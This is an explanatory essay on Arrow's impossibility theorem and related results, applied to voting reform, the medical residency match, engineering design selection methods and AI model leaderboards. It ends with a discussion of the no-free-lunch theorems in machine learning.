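IIA is central to the proof because it forces the rule to rank each pair of options separately, even if the resulting rankings are inconsistent. For example, suppose a rule for three voters and three options treats all voters alike and all options alike. When two voters prefer A to B and one disagrees, the rule can follow the majority, reverse it or declare a tie, and it must do the same for every pair that splits two to one. Following the majority can produce Condorcet's cycle, and reversing it can produce the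 same cycle backward. Declaring a tie fails when the ballots are A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. A and C split two to one, and so do B and C, so the group must rank A level with C and C level with B. A must then be level with B, although all three voters prefer A.

Arrow's theorem is stronger, because it lets the rule favor some voters over others as long as none is a dictator. *Group Decision Making*, Panchal's lecture slides for engineers at Purdue University, outlines a proof that identifies the dictator. The proof starts with ballots that all rank A last, then moves A to the top of one ballot at a time. The group must rank A last at the start and first at the end, and IIA and unanimity together make A jump from last to first in a single step. One voter's ballot causes that jump, and we will call that voter Dana.

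Suppose Dana ranks B above A above C, while the voters who moved before her keep A first and the rest keep A last. Everyone ranks A against B as they did just before the jump, so the group puts B above A. Everyone ranks A against C as they did just after the jump, so the group puts A above C. The group therefore puts B above C, however the other voters rank those two. By IIA, this holds wherever voters place A. Similar steps show that Dana decides every other pair.

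Rules that violate IIA can meet the other conditions. One such rule is the Borda count, which gives each option points for its position on each ballot. In one of Panchal's examples, a designer uses it to choose among four materials after five tests. Two tests rank them A-C-B-D and three rank them B-A-C-D. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, A beats B by 12 points to 11. If the designer drops C, which came third with 7 points, B beats A by one point.

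Restricting the rankings voters can have can also avoid the impossibility. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting doesn't cycle if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the farther it is from their favorite on either side. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The Forest Service's alternatives for the Shoshone forest had a natural order along a line.

### Strategic voting and election reform

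In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem about rules that pick one winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, either it has a dictator or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. If Panchal's five tests were voters, one of the three who prefer B could move A from second place to last, which would drop A to 10 points and let B win with 11.

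The theorem is a worst-case claim, so it can't be used to estimate how often such chances arise. To take one, a voter needs to know roughly how the others will vote, which is easier on a committee of five than in a national election.

Campaigners for voting reform cite Arrow's theorem mostly to justify methods they already favor. Supporters of approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, note that the theorem covers only ranked ballots. Supporters of ranked-choice voting answer critics by pointing out that the theorem implies every ranked method has some flaw. Neither argument shows which method is best, and approval voters still have to decide strategically how many candidates to approve.

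Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting in 2018. Vote splitting explains the decision better than Arrow's theorem does. In 2015 a candidate won a seat on the city commission with 22% of the vote, and the city set up a task force to look for alternatives. The state banned approval voting in 2025. Election officials have little reason to cite Arrow, because legislators or voters choose the voting rules.

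### Measuring the problem in the medical match

Each year the National Resident Matching Program fills about 20,000 jobs for new doctors in the United States. Applicants and hospitals rank each other, and an algorithm assigns the jobs. The algorithm is designed to produce a stable matching, in which no applicant and hospital both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

The economist Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no rule can always produce a stable matching and also make honesty the best policy for everyone on both sides. Two applicants and two hospitals are enough to show this. Ann prefers City Hospital to Mercy, and Ben prefers Mercy to City. City prefers Ben, and Mercy prefers Ann. There are two stable matchings, one that gives both applicants their first choice and one that gives both hospitals theirs. If the rule picks the applicants' favorite, City can get Ben by claiming that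 Ann is unacceptable, because only the hospitals' favorite is then stable. If the rule picks the hospitals' favorite, Ann can get City by claiming that Mercy is unacceptable.

Stability was a hard premise to give up, because Roth had found strong evidence in British markets for new doctors that a computerized match needs it to succeed. The designers could still choose which side to protect. In the 1990s applicants lost confidence in the existing algorithm, which many suspected of favoring hospitals, and the program commissioned Roth to design a new one. In his version, applicants apply to their first choices, hospitals provisionally keep the best applicants and reject the others, and rejected applicants apply to their next choices. In a simple market, no applicant can gain by misreporting their preferences, though a hospital sometimes can.

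The real market is more complicated, partly because couples want jobs near each other. Roth and Peranson (1999), in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, therefore used computational experiments to test how well the theory fit. They found that it was a good approximation and that opportunities for manipulation were "surprisingly small". One reason was that each applicant interviews for only a small fraction of the jobs.

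*How It Works*, National Matching Services' guide for applicants in similar matches, cites this research when it says that only about 0.1% of matches depend on which side proposes. In a simple market, an applicant can gain by misreporting only if another stable matching would give them a better job. If that holds approximately here, around 20 of the 20,000 applicants could have gained by misreporting under a hospital-proposing algorithm.

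The program adopted the new algorithm for the 1998 match, and the change is well documented. Roth, the algorithm's designer, had proved that it could not fully protect both sides, and his theorem helps explain why it protected only one. But applicants' complaints started the redesign, and measurements showed that few applicants had much to gain from it.

### Whether design criteria are like voters

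Engineers also combine rankings when they choose a design. One concept for a car may be the safest, another the cheapest and a third the fastest. In 1996 George Hazelrigg, an engineer at the US National Science Foundation, argued that Arrow's theorem undermined popular ways of making such choices. One was Quality Function Deployment (QFD), which uses a matrix to translate what customers want into engineering specifications. Hazelrigg argued that customers as a group have no consistent set of preferences, and he called methods that assume such a set "logically inconsistent and likely to produce erroneous results".

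Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson replied in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering. They saw design mainly as weighing criteria, which differ from voters. Engineers can give some criteria more weight than others and can compare a gain on one with a loss on another. Preferences on each criterion also tend to be single-peaked, because an engineer usually wants more of something, less of it, or an amount close to a target.

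The argument about weights is weak, since Arrow's theorem already allows unequal weights. The argument about single peaks also has a gap. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) illustrates it with four options, labeled a to d in order of increasing power. Weight ranks them a-b-c-d, the ratio of power to weight ranks them c-b-d-a, and cost ranks them d-a-b-c. Two of the three criteria favor a over b, two favor b over d, and two favor d over a, forming a cycle. Each criterion has a simple direction on its own scale, but Black's result requires a single ordering of the options on which every criterion has one peak. In this example the most powerful option is also the cheapest, which is unusual but possible.

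Comparing gains across criteria is a better way to avoid the impossibility. If a team agrees that saving a kilogram is worth $5, it can convert weight into money and add up the totals. Arrow's theorem then doesn't apply, because the team is using more information than rankings contain. Measuring each criterion precisely is not enough, because a scale can weigh a part to the gram without showing how many grams are worth a dollar.

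In 2005 the philosopher of technology Maarten Franssen replied to Scott and Antonsson that physical measurements do not determine how much a designer values a design, and that Arrow's theorem applies in full to choices with several criteria as well as to choices by teams. His argument is a fair warning about numerical scores that have no agreed meaning, but it is less of a problem for a team that can justify how much of one criterion it would give up for another.

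Others accepted that the theorem applied and asked how much harm it did. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, proved that a common chart for comparing designs in pairs gives the same results as the Borda count. The chart therefore violates IIA, but they doubted that the practical consequences were as bad as the theoretical ones.

### Pugh's comparison matrix

Much of the later argument concerned a method by Stuart Pugh, a British professor of engineering design. A team lists its concepts along the top of a matrix and its criteria down the side. It picks one strong concept, often the market leader, as the "datum". For each criterion, the team marks every other concept as better than the datum (+), worse (−) or about the same (0). It drops weak concepts and invents new ones, often by combining the strengths of two others. It then chooses a new datum and repeats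 the process until one concept stands out.

Nicholson and Collopy (2019), in *Pugh Controlled Convergence and Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which the datum determines the winner. Three microwave ovens rank B-A-C on power, A-C-B on cost and C-B-A on volume. Each plus adds a point and each minus subtracts one:

| Datum | Oven A | Oven B | Oven C | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
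| A | 0 | +1 | −1 | B |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 | C |
| C | +1 | −1 | 0 | A |

This is Condorcet's cycle with criteria in place of voters. The matrix can also go wrong when there is no cycle, because it compares two concepts directly only when one of them is the datum. Suppose three concepts rank A-B-C on both power and cost, but B-C-A on volume. With C as the datum, B scores +3 and A scores +1, although A is better than B on two of the three criteria.

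To find out how often this happens, Nicholson and Collopy applied the method to every possible set of rankings for various numbers of concepts and criteria. Four concepts and five criteria give about 8 million sets, and the result depended on the datum or was wrong in 38% of them. They put the rate for a typical application at about a third.

That is a count of possible inputs, not of real projects. It weights every combination of rankings equally, whereas real criteria are often related, as when a heavier part also costs more. "Wrong" here means that the method did not pick the concept that beats each of the others on most criteria, which is not necessarily the best one if some criteria matter more. The count also relies on treating the matrix as a way to pick a winner, but Pugh wrote that "the matrix does not make the decisions" and meant the repeated rounds to produce better concepts.

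Daniel Frey and colleagues had built a simulation in 2009 that included those rounds. Each concept had a true merit on each criterion, and seven simulated experts judged it with some error. The team entered a plus or minus only when all seven agreed, and it eliminated a concept only if another was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. Between rounds, it could combine two concepts. After three rounds, the chosen concept was on average better than the best of the original ones, even when the experts' errors were as large as the differences between concepts. The choice of datum mattered less than critics had feared, because a weak datum mainly meant that the team eliminated fewer concepts.

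The simulation supports Pugh's emphasis on new ideas, but it makes good ones easy to find by giving each hybrid the better of its two parents' values on every criterion. Real hybrids often involve compromises. For example, a small car with a sports car's engine will not keep its fuel economy. Frey's result therefore depends on how often engineers can find combinations this good, which the simulation does not test.

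### How often five voting rules fail

In *Impossible by design*, McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan (2017) measured people's preferences instead of assuming that every ranking was equally likely. They considered Arrow's theorem relevant mainly to early design work, before a team has agreed on its criteria. Their 51 participants, recruited through two undergraduate courses at Carnegie Mellon University, handled 22 ceramic mugs that varied in height, base width and handle curve, and rated each from 1 to 10. Two of the mugs were identical, and the researchers discarded data from 15 people whose ratings for those two differed by more than a point.

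The researchers used the ratings to build a mathematical model of each person's taste, then generated simulated team members from the spread of those models. The teams had 3 to 15 members and ranked three to six mugs. For each combination of team size and number of mugs, the researchers generated 1,000 sets of preferences based on the ratings and 1,000 sets of random rankings.

They tested five rules. Plurality counts how many members put an option first, and veto counts how many did not put it last. The Borda count awards points by position. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places. Copeland's rule compares every pair of options by majority vote, adding a point for each win and subtracting one for each loss.

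For each set of preferences, the researchers checked unanimity and then tested IIA by removing every possible group of mugs and by adding each of the unused designs one at a time. A rule failed if any of these changes altered the order of the other mugs. To test for strategic voting, they tried every possible false ranking for each team member in turn. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each rule passed:

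| Rule | Arrow's conditions, random | Arrow's conditions, measured | No gain from misreporting, random | No gain from misreporting, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 1.2% | 3.9% | 80.9% | 94.6% |
| Veto | 1.2% | 4.3% | 74.0% | 56.5% |
| Borda | 11.8% | 39.1% | 71.6% | 77.3% |
| Instant runoff | 1.9% | 4.5% | 87.0% | 97.1% |
| Copeland | 15.1% | 66.6% | 88.1% | 97.5% |

Almost all the violations of Arrow's conditions were of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Borda and Copeland never violated unanimity, and the other rules satisfied it in 87 to 97% of cases. Copeland's rule does well because it uses only majority votes between pairs of options, so a third option can change the order of two others only when there is a cycle or a tie. Measured preferences produce fewer cycles than random ones because people's tastes in mugs overlap. With few mugs and a large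 team, Copeland's rule passed more than 80% of the time.

McComb and colleagues recommended it for design teams. To keep the number of options small, they suggested that a large team could split into groups that each develop one concept, then meet to vote on the concepts. They also checked their models against rankings of four mugs that participants had made directly. Four of the rules produced the same group ranking from the models as from the direct rankings, while the veto rule swapped the top two mugs.

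These percentages are probably too optimistic for harder decisions. The simulated tastes all came from a single bell-shaped distribution, so a team was unlikely to split into opposing camps, as it might over whether to spend money on safety or speed. But the test was too strict in another way, because it counted a swap between fourth and fifth place as a failure even if the team only wanted a winner. The choice of rule still mattered a lot. All five rules are subject to Arrow's theorem, but their pass rates with the same measured preferences ranged from 4 to 67%.

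### Whether textbooks and firms changed

Arrow's theorem has reached engineering classrooms, where Panchal's slides cover its proof and both sides of the dispute between Hazelrigg and his critics. Researchers also designed new methods in response. In 2006, for example, See and Lewis proposed a structured procedure for group decisions that was meant to avoid the worst theoretical failures without becoming too complicated.

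Professional guidance became more cautious about what the older methods could do. The National Academies' *Methods, Theories, and Tools*, a chapter of a report on design decisions, agrees with Pugh that his matrix should not be used to make such decisions. It also warns that the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which turns pairwise judgments into percentage scores, violates IIA because adding a new option can change the order of the existing ones. The chapter still recommends the process for some low-stakes decisions.

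There is little sign that firms changed their methods because of the theorem. More than 20 years after Hazelrigg's paper, Nicholson and Collopy still described Pugh's method as common in systems design, though surveys from the middle of that period suggest that most engineers had never used it. In a survey Maria Yang published in 2007, 20% of 106 experienced engineers had used QFD at work and just over 15% had used Pugh's method, which most of its users found useful. In a 2005 survey of Finnish industry, roughly 2% of firms used Pugh's method, while about 40% relied on review meetings, intuition or expert judgment and so had no fixed rule that Hazelrigg's argument could discredit.

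## Arrow's theorem in the ranking of AI models

An AI leaderboard runs many models on the same tests and combines the results into one ranking. This is like an election in which the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. If each test has several metrics, such as accuracy and speed, the metrics can be the voters instead. Leaderboard operators, unlike most engineering firms, usually publish their rules and data, so it is easier to check how often the problems behind Arrow's theorem arise with leaderboards and what people did about them.

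### Three ways to combine results

The simplest rule ranks models by their mean score over all the tests. Another rule, mean win rate, averages the share of other models that a model beats on each test. Without ties, it produces the same order as the Borda count, which gives a model one point for each model it beats on each test.

Suppose a leaderboard lists models A and B. B's developer then submits C and D, two slightly worse versions of B:

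| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean score | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 80 | 60 | 73.3 | 67% | 67% |
| B | 70 | 70 | 75 | 71.7 | 33% | 78% |
| C | 69 | 69 | 74 | 70.7 | – | 44% |
| D | 68 | 68 | 73 | 69.7 | – | 11% |

B overtakes A on win rate only because it beats copies of itself. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the order of A and B did not change on any test. A stays ahead on mean score because each model's mean depends only on its own results. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the mean score, but averaging assumes that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another. If the third test were scored out of 1,000 instead of 100, B would have the higher mean.

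*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) measured how often adding a system changes the order of those already ranked on GLUE, a language benchmark with 30 systems on its leaderboard. Each run started with two random systems and added the others one at a time. On average, the existing order changed about eight times per run under the Borda count, about three times under Copeland's rule, and never under the mean score. The choice of rule also had a large effect on the final ranking, with GLUE's human baseline rising by up to 13 places when another rule replaced the mean.

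### A cycle and a flip in real results

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for both problems in HELM, a set of leaderboards from Stanford University. They used its results for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Three models from 2023 and 2024 got these results in formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
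| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A majority vote across the three metrics therefore produces Condorcet's cycle. But the cycle depends on giving length as much weight as accuracy. The expected answers are single letters, so length mostly shows whether a model added a stray character, and few users would care about that.

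Averaging each model's places on the three metrics avoids cycles but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus had the third-best average among the 15 most accurate models, and GPT-3.5 had the fifth-best. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down a place on time but left GPT-3.5 where it was.

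They found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects and flips like this in 44. Both problems therefore occur in most subjects, but these counts don't measure how often they occur within a subject. The search for cycles covered every combination of three metrics from a list of six: accuracy, running time, two measures of output length and two based on the probabilities that models assign to text. A subject counted if any three of the 22 models formed a cycle on any combination, which allows about 30,000 chances per subject. For flips, a subject counted if the newcomer changed the order of any of the 105 pairs among the top 15 models.

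Another of their experiments gives a better idea of how often majority voting produces a consistent ranking. They took 83 groups of models, most with three to five members, and in every subject counted the rankings by accuracy, time and length as votes. The result was consistent in 81% of cases, and in 84% one model beat each of the others.

Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt had already applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks in 2024. They found a trade-off between diversity, meaning how much the tests disagree about which models are better, and stability, meaning how well the ranking withstands irrelevant changes such as adding a weak model. If every test ranks the models in the same order, adding another model cannot make two of them swap places under any of the three rules, but then one test would be enough. People build benchmarks with many tests because they expect the tests to disagree,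 and that disagreement makes the ranking less stable.

### Rankings that fit on a line

Gordienko and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the conflict disappears. The best known is Black's single-peaked condition, applied to metrics instead of voters. It requires that the models can be arranged on a line so that each metric's scores fall steadily on either side of its best model. The line might run from small models to large ones, with speed highest at the small end and accuracy highest at the large end.

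Such a line prevents cycles when the number of metrics is odd. Suppose majority voting did cycle among three models. The middle model on the line would lose to a second model, which would lose to the third. Any two majorities share at least one metric, so at least one metric would rank the middle model last. But a single-peaked metric never does this, because the middle model is always closer to its favorite than one of the other two is.

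For three models, the condition therefore holds whenever at least one is never last. In the formal logic example, GPT-3.5 is last on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length, so no arrangement of the models along a line satisfies the condition. In the human aging subject, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 each come first on one metric, but the older GPT-4 is never last. Majority voting ranks it first, followed by GPT-3.5 and then the newer GPT-4.

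To see how often this happens, Gordienko and colleagues combined the 83 groups of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics, which gave 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. When they broke ties in reverse alphabetical order instead of alphabetical, the number fell to 1,342.

Much of this success came from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. Four of the six metrics in this experiment were versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly an answer must match the expected text. Sets containing only these metrics met the condition in 411 of 415 settings, while sets that included time or length met it in 1,015 of 3,071, about a third. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the list of models grows. With three metrics, the rankings in a given subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for three models but only 23% of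 the time for nine. An operator cannot rely on this condition, because a public leaderboard may list dozens of models and any new submission can break it.

Majority voting can still work when rankings are not single-peaked. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven older learning algorithms by accuracy, training time and testing time on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets. None of the datasets gave single-peaked rankings, but 40 gave a consistent majority ranking, and 61 had an algorithm that beat each of the others by majority vote. The researchers therefore advise operators to check the majority results directly. If there is no consistent ranking, an operator can name a model that beats every other. If there is no such model, the operator can publish the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

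*Pluralistic Leaderboards* also focuses on the top of the list, but its voters are people. It uses data from LMArena, a website where users compare models' answers. The usual method for such data, Bradley–Terry, gives each model a single strength estimated from its wins and losses. In simulations, the top of the resulting ranking could leave out a model that a large group of users preferred to every model there. The paper proposes algorithms that choose the top models so that this doesn't happen to any sufficiently large group.

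### Two ways to game a leaderboard

A high rank helps to sell a model, so developers have a reason to manipulate the ranking. One way is to train a model on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would need to train on to bring a given model to the top. They assumed that training on a test gives a perfect score on it and changes nothing else. The table shows the median over all the models on each leaderboard:

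| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority voting | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig because it limits what a developer can gain from any one test. Suppose the leader among 100 models scores 70% on each of ten tests and comes first on all of them, while another model scores 60% and comes 50th on all of them. Under the mean score, the second model trails by 100 points in total. Each perfect score adds 40 points, so its developer can put it ahead by training it on three tests. Under mean win rate, a perfect score puts it one place above the leader on that test but leaves it 49 places behind on every other, so the developer would have to train it on all ten.

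The medians include many weak models that nobody would try to push to the top. Mean win rate has a smaller advantage among models that could reach the top by training on five tests or fewer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, about 1% of models could do this under the mean score, 0.5% under mean win rate and 0.3% under majority voting. Majority voting was therefore the safest rule there against the strongest contenders.

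Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of tests to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can solve every case. This worst-case result offers little protection in practice, because standard optimization software found exact answers for both leaderboards.

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2024), which first appeared in 2023, describes mean win rate as "gameable". The word refers to a developer submitting many near-copies of a model, each slightly worse, as B's developer did with C and D. This is consistent with the later result, because the rigging calculations keep the list of models fixed and so leave out this kind of manipulation. The mean score has the opposite strengths, since copies cannot affect it but a few perfect scores can.

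The problem with copies can arise even when no one intends to cheat, because companies often release a model in several sizes, and the larger versions tend to beat the smaller ones on nearly everything. In an early version of HELM, the top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's XXL, swapped places depending on whether the list included Cohere's weaker Medium model. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* cites Arrow's theorem as the best-known limit on rankings of this kind.

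The choice of tests may matter just as much. In the same study, the top two models swapped places in about 22% of new samples drawn from HELM's 16 main tests. A ranking method that satisfies IIA would still have this uncertainty.

### What HELM and MTEB chose

HELM originally used mean win rate. In *HELM Lite*, the announcement of a smaller version, Liang, Mai and colleagues explain that averaging scores across tests is "dubious semantically" because the tests use different metrics. A translation score, for example, is not in the same units as the share of exam questions a model gets right. They acknowledge that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, but they do not mention Arrow.

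In March 2025 Stanford CRFM (2025), the research center that runs HELM, introduced HELM Capabilities, which compared 22 models on five tests. It used the mean score because, according to Gordienko and colleagues, win rates depend on which models are listed and can change a lot with small differences in scores. If ten of a model's 21 rivals are less than a point ahead of it on a test, gaining one point raises its win rate on that test by 48 percentage points. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), from that December, also reports mean scores. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, so another change of rule seems unlikely.

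The switch is a design change that removed a violation of IIA, but there is only indirect evidence that Arrow's theorem prompted it. HELM's operators could see the problem without the theorem, because each new model changed the win rates of those already on the list. They may also have met the theorem in *Efficient Benchmarking*, which HELM's documentation lists among the papers that used its software. Their other reason for the switch, the effect of small score differences, is unrelated to the theorem. The switch also had a drawback by the standard of the later rigging study, since it made training on the tests more rewarding.

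MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks, ranks models by the Borda count, so the scales of its tests don't affect the ranking, but adding a model can change the order of two others. Arrow's theorem alone doesn't explain this choice, because it gives no reason to prefer the Borda count to any other rule that violates IIA. HELM and MTEB gave up different properties, and both choices are consistent with the theorem.

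## No-free-lunch theorems and the choice of algorithms

A leaderboard helps people choose a model only if the models that do best on its tests also do best on the problems those people have. The no-free-lunch theorems show that nothing guarantees this without some assumption about the problems. David Wolpert proved the best-known version for learning algorithms in 1996. In 1997, he and William Macready published a version for algorithms that search for a good solution.

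### What the theorems prove

A learning algorithm uses labeled training data, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, to predict the labels of other inputs. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved that every algorithm has the same average error over all possible labelings, if errors are counted only on inputs outside the training data. An algorithm that does better than average on some labelings must therefore do worse than average on others.

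Three emails are enough to show why. Each is either spam or not, which gives eight possible labelings. Once an algorithm has received the first two labels, only two labelings remain. One makes the third email spam and the other doesn't, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them. The table compares a "repeater", which predicts that the third label will match the second, with a "contrarian", which predicts the opposite:

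| Labels of the three emails | Repeater | Contrarian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| spam, spam, spam | right | wrong |
| spam, spam, not | wrong | right |
| spam, not, spam | wrong | right |
| spam, not, not | right | wrong |
| not, spam, spam | right | wrong |
| not, spam, not | wrong | right |
| not, not, spam | wrong | right |
| not, not, not | right | wrong |

More data doesn't help. With 1,000 emails and 990 known labels, the last ten could still be labeled in 1,024 ways. Every algorithm gets all ten right for one of these, eight or more right for 56, and exactly five right for 252. The average across all 1,024 is five, the same as for coin tosses.

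In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) considered algorithms that search for a high or low value by trying one option after another. Suppose there are three boxes, each either empty or holding a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. Any strategy that never reopens a box finds its first prize in the first box it opens in four arrangements, in the second box in two, and in the third box in one. In the remaining arrangement, all the boxes are empty. Strategies that never repeat an option also perform equally well, averaged over all possible problems, for any finite number of options and values. An algorithm that always moves uphill is therefore no better on average at finding a peak than one that always moves downhill.

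The search theorem compares algorithms by how many different options they try, not by how long they run. It also assumes that an algorithm can learn about a problem only by trying options. It therefore doesn't cover some methods, such as a route planner that abandons a half-built route once it is longer than the best complete route found so far. This can rule out thousands of routes at once without trying them.

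### The uniform average

Both theorems depend heavily on the premise that every possible function has the same weight. This is equivalent to assuming that a coin toss decides each label, so the known labels carry no information about the others. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under this assumption, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue even after a thousand years of blue skies. Nearly all the labelings in the average have as little pattern as the random files that no compressor can shorten.

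The search theorem also holds under a weaker premise. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, if all the functions in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every function you can get by shuffling which option has which value in any of its functions. A set of mountain landscapes would have to include every scrambled version of each landscape, in which a summit might lie next to a valley floor. Igel and Toussaint consider practical problems unlikely to meet this condition, and very few sets do. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets of arrangements are closed under permutation. With ten boxes, 2,047 of more than 10³⁰⁸ are. When a set doesn't meet the condition, some algorithms do better on it than others, but the result doesn't show which ones or by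 how much.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, state a weaker theorem that doesn't rely on an average. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early proof in 1963. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, one can build a sequence whose next digit is always the opposite of the prediction. The program is wrong every time, but a second program can predict the sequence perfectly by running the first and reversing its answers.

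This is a worst-case claim about a sequence built to defeat one program. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves the stronger result that any method of predicting such sequences fails on incomparably more of them than it eventually gets right. That is still a count of possible sequences, most of which have no pattern to learn.

### Whether real problems favor simple patterns

Lattimore and Hutter replaced the uniform average with one that gives more weight to simple patterns. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the pattern. A program that prints a million 1s is very short, whereas a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses usually has to contain nearly all of them.

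Such a preference changes the result for the three emails. Suppose the two labelings in which all the emails have the same label have probability 1/4 each, and the other six have probability 1/12 each. If the first two emails are spam, the third is spam with probability 3/4. Over all eight labelings, the repeater is now right two-thirds of the time and the contrarian one-third.

The general result that Lattimore and Hutter proved is much weaker than this example. It shows only that some algorithm has an average error below one-half if there are enough inputs, and they call it "extremely weak". They also describe an algorithm that picks the simplest labeling consistent with the training data. It does well when the true labeling is simple and the training data are a random sample, but it can fail when the sample isn't random. Suppose the inputs are the 16 four-digit binary numbers, the label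 is the first digit, and the training data are the first eight numbers. Every known label is 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining numbers. Nobody can run this algorithm exactly, because it measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. A preference for simplicity also doesn't solve every problem of this kind. For example, it isn't enough to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

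In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested whether real data tend to have simple patterns and whether neural networks favor such patterns. They first used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. If a network gives each correct yes-or-no label a probability of 90%, a suitable code needs about 0.15 bits per label instead of one. This saves about 85,000 bits for 100,000 labels, so the compression succeeds if the network can be described in fewer bits than that. It succeeded on most of the tabular datasets they tried and on two standard collections of small images. Random labels could almost never be compressed this way, so the labels in these datasets are not random.

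In another experiment, the researchers turned tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well even though neighboring pixels were unrelated. The compressed size of the trained networks was enough to prove limits on their error that accounted for most of their performance.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. This bias toward short formulas was stronger in larger versions of the model. GPT-3 could have learned the bias from its training text, so they generated strings of ten binary digits with untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2 with random parameters. These copies were also more likely to produce strings that repeat a short block, such as 0101010101.

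The compression results are strong evidence against the uniform average, at least for the datasets that researchers share. People tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern, so these datasets may be more regular than problems in general. The GPT-2 result is narrower, because repetition is only one kind of simplicity. The image networks did well on tabular data, but this doesn't show that they were the best choice for it.

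### Cross-validation and its opposite

Researchers usually choose between algorithms by cross-validation. They hold back some of the training data, test each algorithm on it, and keep the one that does best. Wolpert's theorem implies that anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one that does worst, performs equally well on average over all possible labelings.

Learning theorists have proved that cross-validation, given enough data, picks something close to the best candidate on a list, whatever the true labeling is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the no-free-lunch theorem does not undermine such guarantees. The theorem applies to algorithms that receive only data, whereas cross-validation also needs a list of candidates, which users choose based on what they know about the problem. The guarantee is relative to that list. Anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate that performs worst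 on held-out data, has no such guarantee, so there is a good reason to prefer cross-validation. Every method that works from data alone must have an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that favor some patterns over others before it receives any data. Methods like cross-validation let users supply this bias openly through their choice of candidates.

Wolpert (2020) objects in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that most of these guarantees concern errors on all inputs, including the training data, and don't carry over to unseen inputs without an assumption about the labeling.

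Both results are correct, and a small example shows how they can both be true. Suppose two spam filters each classify 500 of 1,000 emails correctly. On the 100 emails used to compare them, the first gets 60 right and the second 45. On the other 900, the first therefore gets 440 right and the second 455. Anti-cross-validation picks the better filter for those 900 emails, but only by 1.7 percentage points. Nearly all possible labelings of the emails resemble this example, because any fixed filter gets about half of a random labeling right. In the rare labelings where one filter is right 90% of the time and the other 10%, cross-validation wins by about 80 points. In the average over all labelings, a huge number of tiny losses cancels these few large wins. Wolpert himself speculates that an imbalance of this sort might eventually justify cross-validation.

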